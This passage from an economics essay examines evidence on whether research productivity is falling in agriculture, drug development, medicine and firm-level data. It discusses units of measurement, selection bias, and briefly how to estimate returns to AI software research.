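The second part of the critique is that Bloom and colleagues compare research with yield growth over the next five years, whereas most agricultural research has its largest effect much later. This lag affects r only if the growth rate of research changes, because otherwise research 20 years ago was growing as fast as research today.

In Alston and Pardey's wheat data, annual spending on breeding rose from just under $100 million in the early 1970s to about $135 million in the late 2010s, in 2019 dollars, which is less than 1% a year. The knowledge stock grew by 3.3% a year, from $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017, because spending had been much lower before 1970. Wheat yields grew by about 0.9% a year, so the estimated returns to wheat research, r, are about 1.4 using annual spending but only 0.27 using the stock, which allows for lags as Alston and Pardey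 recommend.

The two sides also disagree about how much research there was. Alston and Pardey find that the number of scientists breeding wheat stayed at around 200, while Bloom and colleagues find that research effort on wheat seed rose sixfold. The periods and deflators differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Both had to estimate private spending on wheat indirectly, Alston and Pardey partly from wheat's share of the value of farm production. If the number of scientists is the better measure, research productivity in wheat fell by only about half, as yield growth did. Better records of private breeding would do more to settle the disagreement than a better model of lags.

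### Research that keeps yields from falling

Pests and diseases evolve to overcome resistant varieties, so breeders have to keep replacing them. NIMSS's *NC1034*, the description of an American project on the impact of agricultural research, calls this the Red Queen effect, in which a crop must keep adapting because competing organisms keep adapting too. Economists call the breeders' work maintenance research. It may not raise yields, but yields would fall without it. Alston and Pardey give the example of American wheat growers before 1940, who moved north and west into harsher conditions and needed a stream of new varieties just to sustain their yields.

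Measured yield growth therefore understates what research achieves. Suppose wheat yields grow by 2% a year at first and by 1% a year forty years later, while research effort rises sixfold. Measured research productivity falls 12-fold. If yields would have declined by 1% a year without research throughout, research contributes 3 percentage points of growth a year at first and 2 later, and its productivity falls 9-fold.

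If research productivity had stayed constant, the contribution of research to yield growth would have risen sixfold along with effort, from 3% to 18% a year. Pests and other changes would then be destroying 17% of yields every year by the end, which is not believable. But if effort only doubled, as on the wider measure for wheat, constant productivity would imply a loss of 5% a year, and maintenance could explain a good part of the decline in measured productivity. A constant rate of loss also doesn't change the ratio of the growth rates. On a balanced growth path, the first term of the equation with δ must stay constant, so growth in A is still r times growth in effort.

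### Varieties and rates of return

Alston and Pardey count new wheat varieties as direct evidence on breeders' output. The number entering use each year rose from about four in the 1920s to eight in the mid-1950s, 20 to 30 between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 by the mid-2010s. Farmers also replaced varieties sooner. The area-weighted average age of planted varieties fell from 36.4 years in 1919 to 9.3 in 2019. The annual number of new varieties relative to the knowledge stock declined until the early 1990s, levelled off, and then rose after about 2000. Applications for legal protection of new varieties show no decline even before 1990.

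Alston and Pardey add that a review of 492 studies found that returns on agricultural research were as high as ever. They conclude that there is no evidence of a persistent decline in research productivity, and that nobody yet knows how to tell whether ideas are getting harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues have good answers to the evidence from both variety counts and rates of return. Varieties don't all represent the same amount of progress. If breeders release several times as many varieties while yield growth halves, each variety adds much less to yields. Some of the extra varieties are valuable because they suit particular local conditions or resist new pests, but a count doesn't measure that value. A rate of return depends on the value of the harvest as well as on research productivity. If a 1% improvement takes twice as much research but applies to a crop worth twice as much, the return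 is unchanged even though research productivity has halved.

Alston and Pardey also report that a regression based on Bloom and colleagues' equation fits farm productivity badly and estimates a negative effect of research. However, that regression assumes that growth is proportional to research effort, which is the hypothesis Bloom and colleagues set out to reject, so these results support their argument.

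Alston and Pardey also object to counting ideas as percentage improvements, but for corn, doing so accounts for little of the decline in research productivity. Yields rose about 1.7-fold over the forty years, so the bushels gained each year per effective researcher still fell about 30-fold on the seed-only measure and sevenfold on the wider one.

The slowdown may have other explanations. *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston, 2024) examines three: the path of the knowledge stock, the end of a wave of clustered inventions, and the near completion of agriculture's structural transformation. The end of a wave of inventions is hard to distinguish from ideas getting harder to find. If the slowdown came from the transformation nearing completion, r estimated from the earlier years would be too high, because the transformation's gains did not come entirely from research.

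### Correcting r for a complementary input

The bias from a complementary input is easy to calculate if we know how fast the input grew and how strongly it affects output. Let B be the part of the technology level that research improves, X the complementary input, and γ the percentage by which output rises when X rises by 1%:

A = B · X^γ

growth of A = growth of B + γ · (growth of X)

The true r is the growth of B divided by the growth of research effort, but the growth-rate ratio uses the growth of A. Research effort cancels, so

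measured r / true r = (growth of A) / (growth of A − γ · growth of X) = 1/(1 − s)

where s is the share of growth that came from the complementary input. If s is a quarter, the estimate is a third too high, and if s is a half, it is twice the true value. The bias can be far larger when the input has grown very quickly, as computing power has for AI models. If X shrank, s is negative and the estimate is too low.

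For corn on the wider measure, yields grew by 1.39% a year and research effort by 4.2%, so the growth-rate ratio is 0.33. In Nebraska, nitrogen use rose by about 1.2% a year, and the resulting yield gain implies a γ of about 0.3. If the same figures had held nationally from 1969 to 2009, nitrogen would have contributed 0.3 × 1.2, or 0.36 percentage points, to annual yield growth. That would leave 1.03% a year for everything else and lower r to 1.03/4.2, or about 0.25. Doubling research while holding nitrogen use fixed would then raise yields by 19% in the long run instead of 26%.

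The correction assumes that farmers would have used the extra nitrogen anyway. If they used it because new hybrids could turn it into grain, some of the 0.36 points is due to research, and r lies between 0.25 and 0.33. Trials of old and new hybrids at several nitrogen levels would narrow that range, because they measure each hybrid's response separately.

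## Drug approvals, mortality and the unit of an idea

Health care takes up about 18% of US GDP, so medicine is an important case in studying whether research has become less productive. But medical progress has no obvious unit. A bushel of corn in 2009 was much like a bushel in 1969, while one new drug may cure millions of people and another may slightly prolong a few hundred lives. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress by the number of new drugs and by the years of life saved as fewer people die of a disease. They count absolute gains for both measures, but percentage gains for chips, crops and the whole economy. The choice between absolute and percentage gains can determine whether research productivity appears to rise or fall.

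### New drugs

The first measure is the number of new molecular entities that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year. A new molecular entity is a drug that is not a version of an existing one. The cholesterol drug Zocor and the cancer drug Taxol were examples when they first appeared. Research effort is the spending that drug companies report to their trade association, divided by the wage of graduates. Between 1970 and 2014, effort rose about 9-fold. Approvals per effective researcher fell about 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, and in 2014 were about 5-fold lower than in 1970. Bloom and colleagues also report that effort grew 6.0% a year, which would amount to a 14-fold rise by 2014.

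The result also depends on the final year, because approvals vary so much from year to year. According to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency's drug centre approved 22 novel drugs in 2016 and 59 in 2018. If research effort were the same in both years, a series ending in 2016 would show a fall in productivity 2.7 times as large as one ending in 2018.

A longer record shows a steeper decline, which Jack Scannell and his co-authors named Eroom's law in 2012, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell's later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine years. Part of the fall reflects higher pay. If graduates' real pay grew by 1% a year throughout, as it did between 1995 and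 2015, drugs per effective researcher fell about 55-fold. Over the same period, many of the tools of drug research became far cheaper, including DNA sequencing and the automated screening of compounds.

Approval rules and research ethics explain some of the decline. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today but may have been very productive. An approval from that period also means something different from one today, though both count equally.

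Scannell puts more weight on competition from old drugs. Once a patent expires, generic copies often sell for around 10% of the original price and work just as well. Generics have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% now. A new antidepressant has to improve on many cheap ones, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which animal and laboratory tests poorly predict what will help patients.

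Scannell argues that a stock of good generic drugs can make research unrewarding even if ideas are no harder to find. For estimating r, this still counts as diminishing returns, because the exponent β covers any way in which past progress makes further progress more expensive, and those drugs are past progress. Stricter approval rules raise costs regardless of how good medicine already is, so an estimate that attributes their effect to β makes r too low. Bloom and colleagues, citing Akcigit and Liu, mention another possible cause, which is that companies may increasingly repeat each other's failed projects. Such duplication would belong in λ.

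### Has the decline reversed?

The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010 and has approved roughly twice as many since, averaging about 47 a year from 2016 to 2025. Scannell describes the resulting rise in approvals per dollar as modest compared with the earlier fall, and notes that each new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Half of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, which the FDA defines as affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Genetics has made some of these diseases easier to work on, because researchers can identify the faulty mechanism and the patients who have it.

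Costs at the largest companies have kept rising. The consultancy Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the average cost of bringing a drug to market at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. If graduate pay grew by 3.3% a year between those dates, as it did from 1995 to 2015, the cost in effective researchers rose by almost 40%. The expected financial return on these companies' late-stage drugs recovered from 1.2% in 2022 to 7.0% in 2025, but the 2025 figure would have been 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes. Financial returns also depend on what buyers will pay, as well as on research productivity.

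*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review covering the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, found that efficiency stabilised between 2012 and 2023 but that too many drugs still failed in late trials for a sustained recovery. This seems the best reading of the evidence, since the long fall in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010 and nobody has yet shown a lasting improvement in what research achieves for patients.

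### Years of life saved

Counting years of life avoids treating every drug as equally valuable. Suppose that people face two risks of death that do not change with age: a yearly rate d₁ from the disease under study and d₂ from everything else. Then

life expectancy = 1/(d₁ + d₂)

and a small fall in d₁ raises life expectancy by

years gained = [d₁/(d₁ + d₂)] · [1/(d₁ + d₂)] · (proportional fall in d₁)

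The first term is the disease's share of all deaths, the second is the average number of years a person loses by dying of it, and the third is the percentage fall in its death rate. For example, if d₁ is 1% and d₂ is 3%, then life expectancy is 25 years and the disease causes a quarter of deaths. Cutting d₁ by 4% adds 0.25 × 25 × 0.04 = 0.25 years per person, or 250 years of life per 1,000 people. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo showed in 2003 that almost the same formula holds when the risks vary with age.

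The formula has diminishing returns, so discoveries that each reduce deaths from a disease by the same percentage save fewer and fewer years. If d₁ has already fallen to 0.5%, for example, the disease causes only a seventh of deaths, and cutting d₁ by another 4% adds 0.16 years.

Data on research spending by disease are hard to obtain, so Bloom and colleagues use the number of articles about each disease in PubMed, the database of the US National Library of Medicine. A narrower measure counts only articles that the library has labelled as clinical trials. Articles are the input to research here, although many studies treat them as the output, and research productivity is the number of years of life saved per article.

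| Disease | Period | Rise in publications | Fall in productivity per publication | Rise in trials | Fall in productivity per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

The figures imply that the number of years saved was almost three times as high in 2006 as in 1975 for all cancers, about 30% lower for breast cancer, and nearly unchanged for heart disease.

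The productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. The gain per cancer trial dropped from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one in 2006. The gain for all cancers peaked around 1990 at more than 100 years of life per 1,000 people and fell to about 60 in the 2000s. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder. The Jones equation with a constant positive β cannot produce this pattern, because it implies that research productivity only falls as the technology improves.

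### What else changes survival

Earlier diagnosis could account for part of the rise and fall. Bloom and colleagues calculate cancer mortality from the share of patients who survive five years after diagnosis. Suppose a tumour is diagnosed from symptoms in 1986 and kills the patient in 1990. If a scan had found it in 1984, the patient would have counted as a five-year survivor, even if treatment did nothing and the patient still died in 1990. Screening also raises the survival rate by finding tumours that would never have killed anyone. Both effects grow while screening spreads and level off once it is routine. Mammography spread in the 1980s and blood tests for prostate cancer around 1990, so the timing fits, but these data are not enough to determine how much of the peak is due to earlier diagnosis.

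A decline in smoking affects the cancer and heart disease measures differently. It prevents many cancers, but people who never get cancer aren't counted in the survival rate, so the cancer figures leave out most of the benefit. For heart disease, Bloom and colleagues use the death rate of everyone aged 55 to 64, because much of the improvement came from people not developing the disease. That rate therefore includes the deaths prevented by people giving up smoking. Less smoking raises measured output alongside research, as fertiliser does for crops, although research also revealed the danger of smoking.

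The input series may be less reliable than the output series. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Medical Research as a Productivity Indicator*, found that many articles labelled as clinical trials are reviews or other papers that only discuss trials, and that these errors became more common over time. The number of articles with the basic "clinical trial" label fell from 19,937 in 2005 to 7,518 in 2006, the last year of the cancer series, apparently because the library switched to more specific labels.

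Durvasula and colleagues trained language models, with error rates below 5%, to identify articles that report the results of drug trials. They found about 150,000 such articles from 2010 to 2022, and the number per year barely changed. The number of other papers that cite trials nearly doubled, mainly because of growth in China, and the number of literature reviews also rose substantially. Durvasula and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support a decline in medical research productivity over this period.

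The new count casts doubt on the 14-fold and 24-fold increases in trials but cannot replace them. It starts four years after the cancer series ends and overlaps with the heart disease series by only two years. Durvasula and colleagues also assume steady improvement in health instead of measuring it. Counting trials gives a small early study the same weight as one with thousands of patients, so research effort may have grown even though the number of trials did not.

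### Absolute and percentage gains

Bloom and colleagues measure gains in life expectancy in years instead of percentages because life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line. In the United States it has increased by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and the highest national life expectancy for women has risen by 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Income per person grew exponentially over the same period, so they treat a constant number of years gained as the medical equivalent of constant economic growth. For drugs, they count approvals instead of the percentage added to the existing stock, because the number approved each year has shown little trend.

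Both choices make the decline in research productivity look smaller, since a constant gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Bloom and colleagues therefore did not exaggerate the decline by switching units. But if economists choose for each field the unit in which progress has been steady, research productivity must fall wherever research effort has grown. The result then adds little to the observation that effort has grown.

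In some cases, the two conventions give opposite answers. The following figures are for an invented type of battery.

| Decade | Capacity at start | Capacity at end | Researchers | Units gained per researcher | Percentage gained per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 200 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| Second | 200 | 340 | 120 | 1.17 | 0.58% |
| Third | 340 | 536 | 144 | 1.36 | 0.40% |

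The researchers became 36% more productive if an idea is a fixed amount of extra capacity, but 60% less productive if it is a fixed percentage improvement.

The Jones equation shows when this happens. Multiplying both sides by A gives the absolute gain:

increase in A per year = θ · A^(1−β) · I^λ

With λ = 1, the absolute gain per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β) and the percentage gain to A^(−β). When β is between 0 and 1, the absolute gain therefore rises with A while the percentage gain falls. This happened with chips, which have a β of 0.2. Between 1971 and 2014, the percentage gain per researcher fell 18-fold, but the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. For corn and the US economy, β is well above 1, so research productivity fell on both measures, and the choice between them matters much less than it does for chips.

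### How the unit changes r

Even after an economist has decided to use percentages, r depends on which quantity the percentages refer to. Suppose that one person measures a technology by A and another by B = A^k, where k is a positive constant. B grows k times as fast as A, so

growth rate of B = k · θ · A^(−β) · I^λ = k · θ · B^(−β/k) · I^λ

This is the Jones equation again, with the same λ but β divided by k. Since r = λ/β, replacing A with A^k multiplies r by k.

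This is why r for chips falls from 5.1 to about 2.6 when one counts transistors along an edge instead of over the surface. Both values are correct. Doubling research effort multiplies the surface count by about 34 and the edge count by about 6, the square root of 34. Research productivity falls by the same factor in either unit, because the surface count always grows at twice the rate of the edge count. Raising the count to a different power changes r but cannot turn a decline in research productivity into a rise.

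Taking logarithms changes the model itself. If L is the natural logarithm of A, then

increase in L per year = θ · e^(−βL) · I^λ

In the Jones equation, research gets harder in proportion to a power of the technology level. Here it gets exponentially harder as L rises, and no choice of constants makes the two equations equivalent. Dividing growth rates anyway would give an r that keeps falling. Suppose A grows by 5% a year and effort by 10%, so r is 0.5. When A is 100, its natural logarithm is 4.6 and grows by 1.1% a year, which gives an r of 0.11. When A reaches 10,000, its logarithm is 9.2 and grows by 0.54% a year, which gives an r of 0.054.

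Life expectancy poses the reverse problem. Under Erdil and colleagues' rule for choosing A, a quantity that rises linearly should enter the equation as its exponential. Life expectancy rises by 0.18 years per year, so e^(life expectancy) grows by 18% a year if measured in years and by 1.8% if measured in decades. If research effort grows by 4% a year, r is 4.5 using years and 0.45 using decades. Bloom and colleagues therefore report no β for any of their medical cases, noting that the units would matter.

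### Is percentage growth the right benchmark?

Bloom and colleagues call their percentage definition of an idea "clearly just a convenient definition", which is why they thought a title about exponential growth might have been more accurate. The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, agreed that progress is getting harder under their equation, but asked why that equation should be the benchmark. Nintil adds that some technologies improve linearly and others faster than exponentially, at least for a time. The same post quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks we should always have expected exponentially growing inputs to produce constant progress.

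Alexander's expectation is reasonable given the record, but there is no obvious reason it has to be true. As Nintil points out, researchers' tools improve too. A particle collider is far more complex than Marie Curie's laboratory, but its builders had computers and better materials. If tools improved as fast as problems got harder, β would be zero, so measuring β is a way to find out whether tools are keeping up.

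Counting patents gives a different answer again. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents a study of patenting by US firms over 45 years, which found that patents per unit of research have risen and that the link between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. Companies may now patent smaller inventions, though the steady link to productivity is some evidence against this. Bloom and colleagues cite patent statistics to support their definition, because for most of the twentieth century these were consistent with each idea raising productivity by a constant percentage. The statistics support it less well in recent decades, when patenting has grown but productivity growth has not.

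The best defence of percentages is that Bloom and colleagues wanted to test fully endogenous growth theory, whose prediction is about percentage growth. Percentages also suit living standards, because an extra $1,000 a year matters much more to someone who earns $2,000 than to someone who earns $100,000. DeLong is unsurprised that an innovation adds less to people's well-being when they are already rich, but this smaller benefit is also a reason to ask how much research it takes to raise incomes by a given percentage.

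This defence works well for the whole economy. It is weaker for a single technology, since people do not need corn yields to grow by the same percentage forever. It does not cover the medical cases, because the theory does not predict years of life saved per researcher without an added assumption about how life expectancy relates to income. For practical questions, it is often better to avoid the word "idea". Raising corn yields from 150 to 180 bushels per acre takes the same number of researchers whether the improvement is described as 30 bushels or as 20%.

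### The unit that the AI feedback loop requires

Forecasters have less freedom to choose a unit for AI, because they want to know whether better software would supply enough extra research effort to speed up its own improvement. This requires r to exceed 1 when A is proportional to the research effort that the software supplies on fixed hardware. Measuring progress by A² instead would double both r and the threshold, so the forecast would stay the same.

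A measure that rises in a straight line has to be converted before it can be used to calculate r. Suppose the score on some test of AI systems rises by 5 points a year while research effort grows by 25% a year. If every 10 points doubles the amount of research that the software can do on the same hardware, A grows by about 35% a year and r is 1.4. If a doubling takes 20 points, A grows by about 17% a year and r is 0.7. The number of points per doubling is a fact about the software, unlike the choice between years and decades for life expectancy, which was arbitrary. Researchers could estimate it by running older and newer systems on identical hardware and comparing how much research each completes.

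## Firm-level estimates and who is left out of them

Chips, crops and medicine are unusually well documented, so they may not be typical of the economy. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied American companies in general. Company data also allow another test of the product-variety theory, because some versions of it treat each company as a separate product. If the number of chipmakers grows as fast as research on chips, research per company stays constant, and research productivity within each company might also stay constant.

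### The listed-company study

Bloom and colleagues used Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts, and began with 15,128 companies that had reported research spending since 1980. As before, they divided this spending by the wage of graduates to measure research effort. They measured output as a company's average annual growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker over each of four periods. These were the 1980s, the 1990s, 2000–2007 and 2010–2015, which leaves out the financial crisis years of 2008 and 2009.

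The table gives the average fall in research productivity, with the number of companies in brackets.

| Output | Followed over two decades | Three decades | Four decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.9-fold (1,712) | 9.2-fold (469) | 40.3-fold (149) |
| Market value | 3.4-fold (1,124) | 6.3-fold (335) | 14.0-fold (125) |
| Employment | 2.8-fold (1,395) | 18.2-fold (319) | 31.5-fold (101) |
| Sales per worker | 2.2-fold (1,444) | 2.5-fold (337) | 3.5-fold (109) |

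The 40.3-fold fall took thirty years and the 3.9-fold fall took ten, so the annual rates of decline are similar (12.3% and 13.6%). In the two-decade sample, research effort doubled and sales growth roughly halved. In chips, by contrast, growth held steady and the whole fall came from rising effort. The firm-level estimates are therefore much more sensitive to anything that slows a company's growth for reasons unrelated to research.

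Research productivity fell at 78% of companies over two decades, 88% over three and 85% over four, where chance alone would give about half. The share of companies with constant research productivity is less informative. Research productivity changed by less than 1% a year at only 3.0%, 4.3% and 4.7% of companies in the three sales samples, but company growth is so erratic that this share could be small even if true research productivity were constant everywhere. For example, if chance gave the measured annual changes a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, only about 8% of companies would fall within that band.

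For companies followed over three decades, Bloom and colleagues report a β of 1.1 using sales, 0.9 using market value and 1.8 using employment, so r is 0.9, 1.1 and 0.6 respectively. A β of 1.1 and an 11.1% annual fall in research productivity imply that sales grew by about 10% a year. Research effort grew by 6.7% a year, so the ratio of the two growth rates gives a higher r of 1.5. The two methods disagree because the companies were not on a balanced growth path, as their growth was slowing.

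### How companies get into the sample

The data cover only listed companies that report research spending, which are mostly large and disproportionately manufacturers. Many companies list their shares while they are growing fast, so their growth is likely to slow afterwards, which would exaggerate the decline in research productivity. Changes in reporting could also exaggerate it, because a company's research effort appears to rise when it begins to report research spending that it used to include in general expenses.

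To be included, a company also needs at least three years of growth figures in a decade. This reduces the effect of a single good or bad year, but it excludes some companies that larger ones soon bought. The buyer's sales jump in the decade of the purchase, but it still employs the extra researchers afterwards, so its next decade looks unproductive by comparison.

Bloom and colleagues drop any decade in which a company's output shrank, on the grounds that innovation does not cause negative growth. But this can exclude research that failed, which should count when estimating returns. Suppose two companies each expand their research by 6% a year, and one's sales grow by 12% a year while the other's fall by 8%. Average sales growth is 2%, so the ratio of sales growth to research growth is 0.33. Dropping the shrinking company raises the ratio to 2, which makes the returns to research look too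 high.

The effect of dropping decades in which a company shrinks depends on when those decades occur. If companies shrink more often in later decades, the rule hides part of the decline in research productivity. If a company shrinks at first and then recovers, the rule removes a case of improvement.

Finally, a company has to appear in consecutive decades. Only 149 companies, about 1% of the original number, do so for all four decades when output is measured by sales. Companies that last this long usually did well early on, some of them by luck. Luck rarely continues, so the average survivor's growth slows even if research is no harder than before. But the requirement can also hide a decline in research productivity, because a company whose research stops producing anything may go bankrupt, and the average then leaves out its collapse.

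### Companies that mature

Suppose a company lists its shares while it is growing fast, and then matures. This maturing can look like falling research productivity.

| Decade since listing | Researchers | Sales growth per year | Growth per 10 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 20 | 10% | 5% |
| Third | 40 | 5% | 1.25% |

Research productivity falls fourfold each decade and 16-fold in total. Suppose one such company goes public every decade and each closes after its third decade. Every decade then has one company at each stage, so the group always has 70 researchers and average growth of 11.7%. The group's research productivity is constant, yet every company followed over time shows a steep decline. From one decade to the next, each company doubles its research effort and grows half as fast, which matches the two-decade result for sales in Bloom and colleagues.

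Productivity growth at real companies also slows with age. According to Equitable Growth's *Old companies may be slowing down the U.S. economy*, new firms' productivity grows by 15% in their first year and by almost nothing in their fifth. About two-thirds of the early growth comes from resources moving to more productive firms, and the rest from the failure of less productive ones. Listed companies are usually older than these firms, so their slowdown should be more gradual.

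One could separate ageing from a change over time by comparing companies that listed in the 1980s with those that listed in the 2000s, each in its first decade on the market. If the later group needed more researchers for the same growth, ageing could not be the reason. Ageing also can't explain the decline for the whole economy, where the total number of researchers, unlike in the example, did not stay constant. But because ageing could explain the decline within companies, the company data are much weaker as separate evidence against the product-variety theory.

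### Sales taken from rivals

Bloom and colleagues prefer sales and employment to sales per worker because, in standard models, a company's productivity gains show up in its size. A company that becomes more productive expands until an extra worker is worth no more there than elsewhere. Earlier studies also found that a company's market value rises on news that it has received a patent.

However, a company's size depends on how it compares with its competitors. Suppose two companies each sell $50 million a year in a market of fixed size. If one improves its product and takes $10 million of sales from the other, its sales grow by 20% and its rival's fall by 20%. The positive-growth rule removes the rival from the sample, leaving 20% growth in a market that did not grow. If both companies improve equally, neither gains sales, so their measured research productivity is zero although their customers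 have better products.

Prices cause a similar problem. The study adjusts sales for general inflation, not for the quality of each product, so a chipmaker that doubles the number of transistors on a chip and sells it at the same price shows no growth.

Competition of this kind may have intensified. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the return on an extra dollar of research capital had doubled since the 1970s. In their model, companies invest until

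return on research = (cost of research) · (interest rate + rate of obsolescence)

where obsolescence is the rate at which rivals' products make a company's knowledge commercially worthless. With a cost of 1, an interest rate of 5% and obsolescence of 15%, for example, the return is 20%. If the return rises to 40% while the interest rate falls to 3%, obsolescence must have reached 37%. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research did fall, so Ando and colleagues infer that obsolescence rose sharply. They cite the early spreadsheet program VisiCalc, which faced more than 18 rivals before a program that Lotus introduced in 1983 took over as market leader.

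That inference assumes that companies invest the most profitable amount. A second estimate, based on how companies respond to their rivals' research, also shows rising obsolescence, but neither method measures it directly.

Ando and colleagues also ask why companies kept expanding their research if its productivity was falling by 8% to 10% a year. One answer is that a company with a larger market can profit from smaller percentage improvements. Another is that a product that displaces a rival's can be very profitable for its maker while adding little to total output. Companies can therefore earn high returns on research even if r is low for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies may have shifted towards "defensive" research that protects their market position.

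### The robustness checks

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for sales over three decades with different rules.

| Change to the method | Companies | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold |
| Raise growth rates below 1% to 1% | 986 | 2.3-fold | 7.9-fold |
| Also cap an equal number of the highest rates | 986 | 2.3-fold | 6.0-fold |
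| Keep only companies whose research grew | 356 | 5.1-fold | 11.6-fold |
| Drop companies with any decade of decline | 367 | 5.6-fold | 17.9-fold |
| Use median instead of mean annual growth | 586 | 3.8-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Weight all companies equally | 469 | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold |

Counting any growth rate below 1% as 1% brings shrinking companies back into the sample and more than doubles its size. Research productivity still falls 6- to 8-fold, so the positive-growth rule did not create the decline. The exact figure is less meaningful because it depends on the 1% minimum, which is arbitrary. If a company's growth drops from 10% to −5%, that counts as a tenfold fall in growth, but with a minimum of 0.1% it would count as a hundredfold fall.

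Dropping every company with a decade of decline nearly doubles the result, to 17.9-fold, so selecting for success can change the estimate a great deal. The equally weighted result matches the original in every digit. That would be a surprising coincidence, so it may be a copying error.

All of these checks use listed companies that were present in three decades. None compares companies of the same age or separates new sales from sales taken from rivals. The checks show that the decline does not come from a few extreme growth rates, but because of these limits they do not identify its cause.

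### The same method in Germany and China

*A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applied the same rules to two other countries. Its German data come from an official innovation survey of 64,902 firms between 1992 and 2017. Half of the firms have 31 or fewer employees, and most are not listed. If the American result came only from studying listed companies, it should have disappeared in the German data.

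German research productivity fell by 7.8% a year measured by sales, 7.0% measured by employment and 2.4% measured by sales per worker. The survey also records sales of new products, which are closer to the results of research than total sales. On that measure, research productivity fell by 3.7% a year while research effort grew by 4.9%, so the growth rate of new-product sales rose slightly. The average fall across the four measures was 5.2% a year, which halves research productivity in about 13 years.

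The survival problem is worse in Germany than in the United States. The survey is voluntary, and only 1,121 firms, under 2% of the total, qualified for the sales-based calculation. Larger firms also account for most of the average decline.

Boeing and Hünermund studied 3,947 listed companies in China between 2001 and 2019. Research effort grew by 21% to 24% a year, while research productivity fell by 15% to 29% a year. At the average rate of 23.8%, research productivity would halve every three years. However, companies were moving from growth through investment towards growth through innovation, and the decline slowed to 7.3% a year within the 2010s. When output is measured by employment, its growth more than doubled from one decade to the next, and research productivity fell only because effort grew faster. An r estimated from such a transition is weak evidence about research in an established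 field.

The replication shows that the result is not limited to American companies, but it uses the same selection rules, so it cannot rule out bias from those rules.

### Patents as the output of research

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* to measuring ideas by the growth that follows, since growth can slow for many reasons other than a shortage of ideas. They therefore ask separately how many patents companies get from their research and how much growth follows from those patents.

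The panel covers US private nonfarm employers from 1977 to 2021, including small, unlisted and short-lived companies. It links 92% of the patent records of US owners to companies. Research spending data come from government surveys whose respondents account for about 60% of patents, so some selection remains.

Adjusted for consumer price inflation, patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the mid-2010s. Among listed companies, the same ratio ended below where it started. Studying only listed companies can therefore reverse the apparent trend. Listed companies' share of US patents fell from 63% to 55%, while manufacturers' share fell from over 70% to about 30%.

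The choice of deflator does not explain the rise. Fort and colleagues used consumer prices, which rose more slowly than graduates' pay. If real graduate pay grew by 1% a year, patents per effective researcher roughly doubled.

Within companies, doubling accumulated research was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s (estimated elasticities of 0.26 and 0.48). This elasticity is a company-level analogue of λ, so we can't infer from its rise whether β is zero.

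In Fort and colleagues' equations, the number of patents that companies get from the same amount of research declines over time only if β is above 1. With a β between 0 and 1, it would still rise as the stock of patents grew. They found a significant long-term decline in only two of 18 versions of their analysis. But one of those two uses the most direct measures, ordinary patents and research spending, and they accept that it gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to find.

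### Counting patents or percentages

Much of the apparent conflict with Bloom and colleagues comes from measuring ideas in different units. Patents per dollar uses an absolute count, while Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement. Research spending rose 2.9-fold over the period. If patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, the number of new patents each year rose about 4.4-fold. If spending and annual patents had both grown at steady rates, the stock of patents would have grown at a constant percentage rate, and its percentage growth per research dollar would have fallen 2.9-fold. The growth-rate ratio would then give an r of about 1.4 for patents. The growth rate of the actual patent stock increased, so the fall was probably smaller, but rising patents per dollar are consistent with a positive β.

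Fort and colleagues then estimated how growth in a company's stock of patents relates to growth in its sales per worker, allowing for its size and age. Patent growth 10 percentage points higher was associated with sales per worker growing 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017, so the link strengthened. But after allowing for patents, companies' average growth rose until the early 1990s and then declined.

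In a related calculation, patents predicted 1 to 4 percentage points of growth in total sales in each five-year period, and about a quarter of the total growth from 1977 to 2017. That contribution did not trend upwards, although research spending nearly tripled. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, therefore fell even on these estimates.

Fort and colleagues offer several explanations for the puzzle. Innovation is unpredictable, and some American companies now make and sell more abroad, but the data don't include those sales. Their measure of growth also counts a company's first patent as a 200% increase, so the company's patent growth must slow afterwards, which is another case of the maturing-company problem. They put most emphasis on spillovers, since an idea can raise output at many companies besides the one that patented it.

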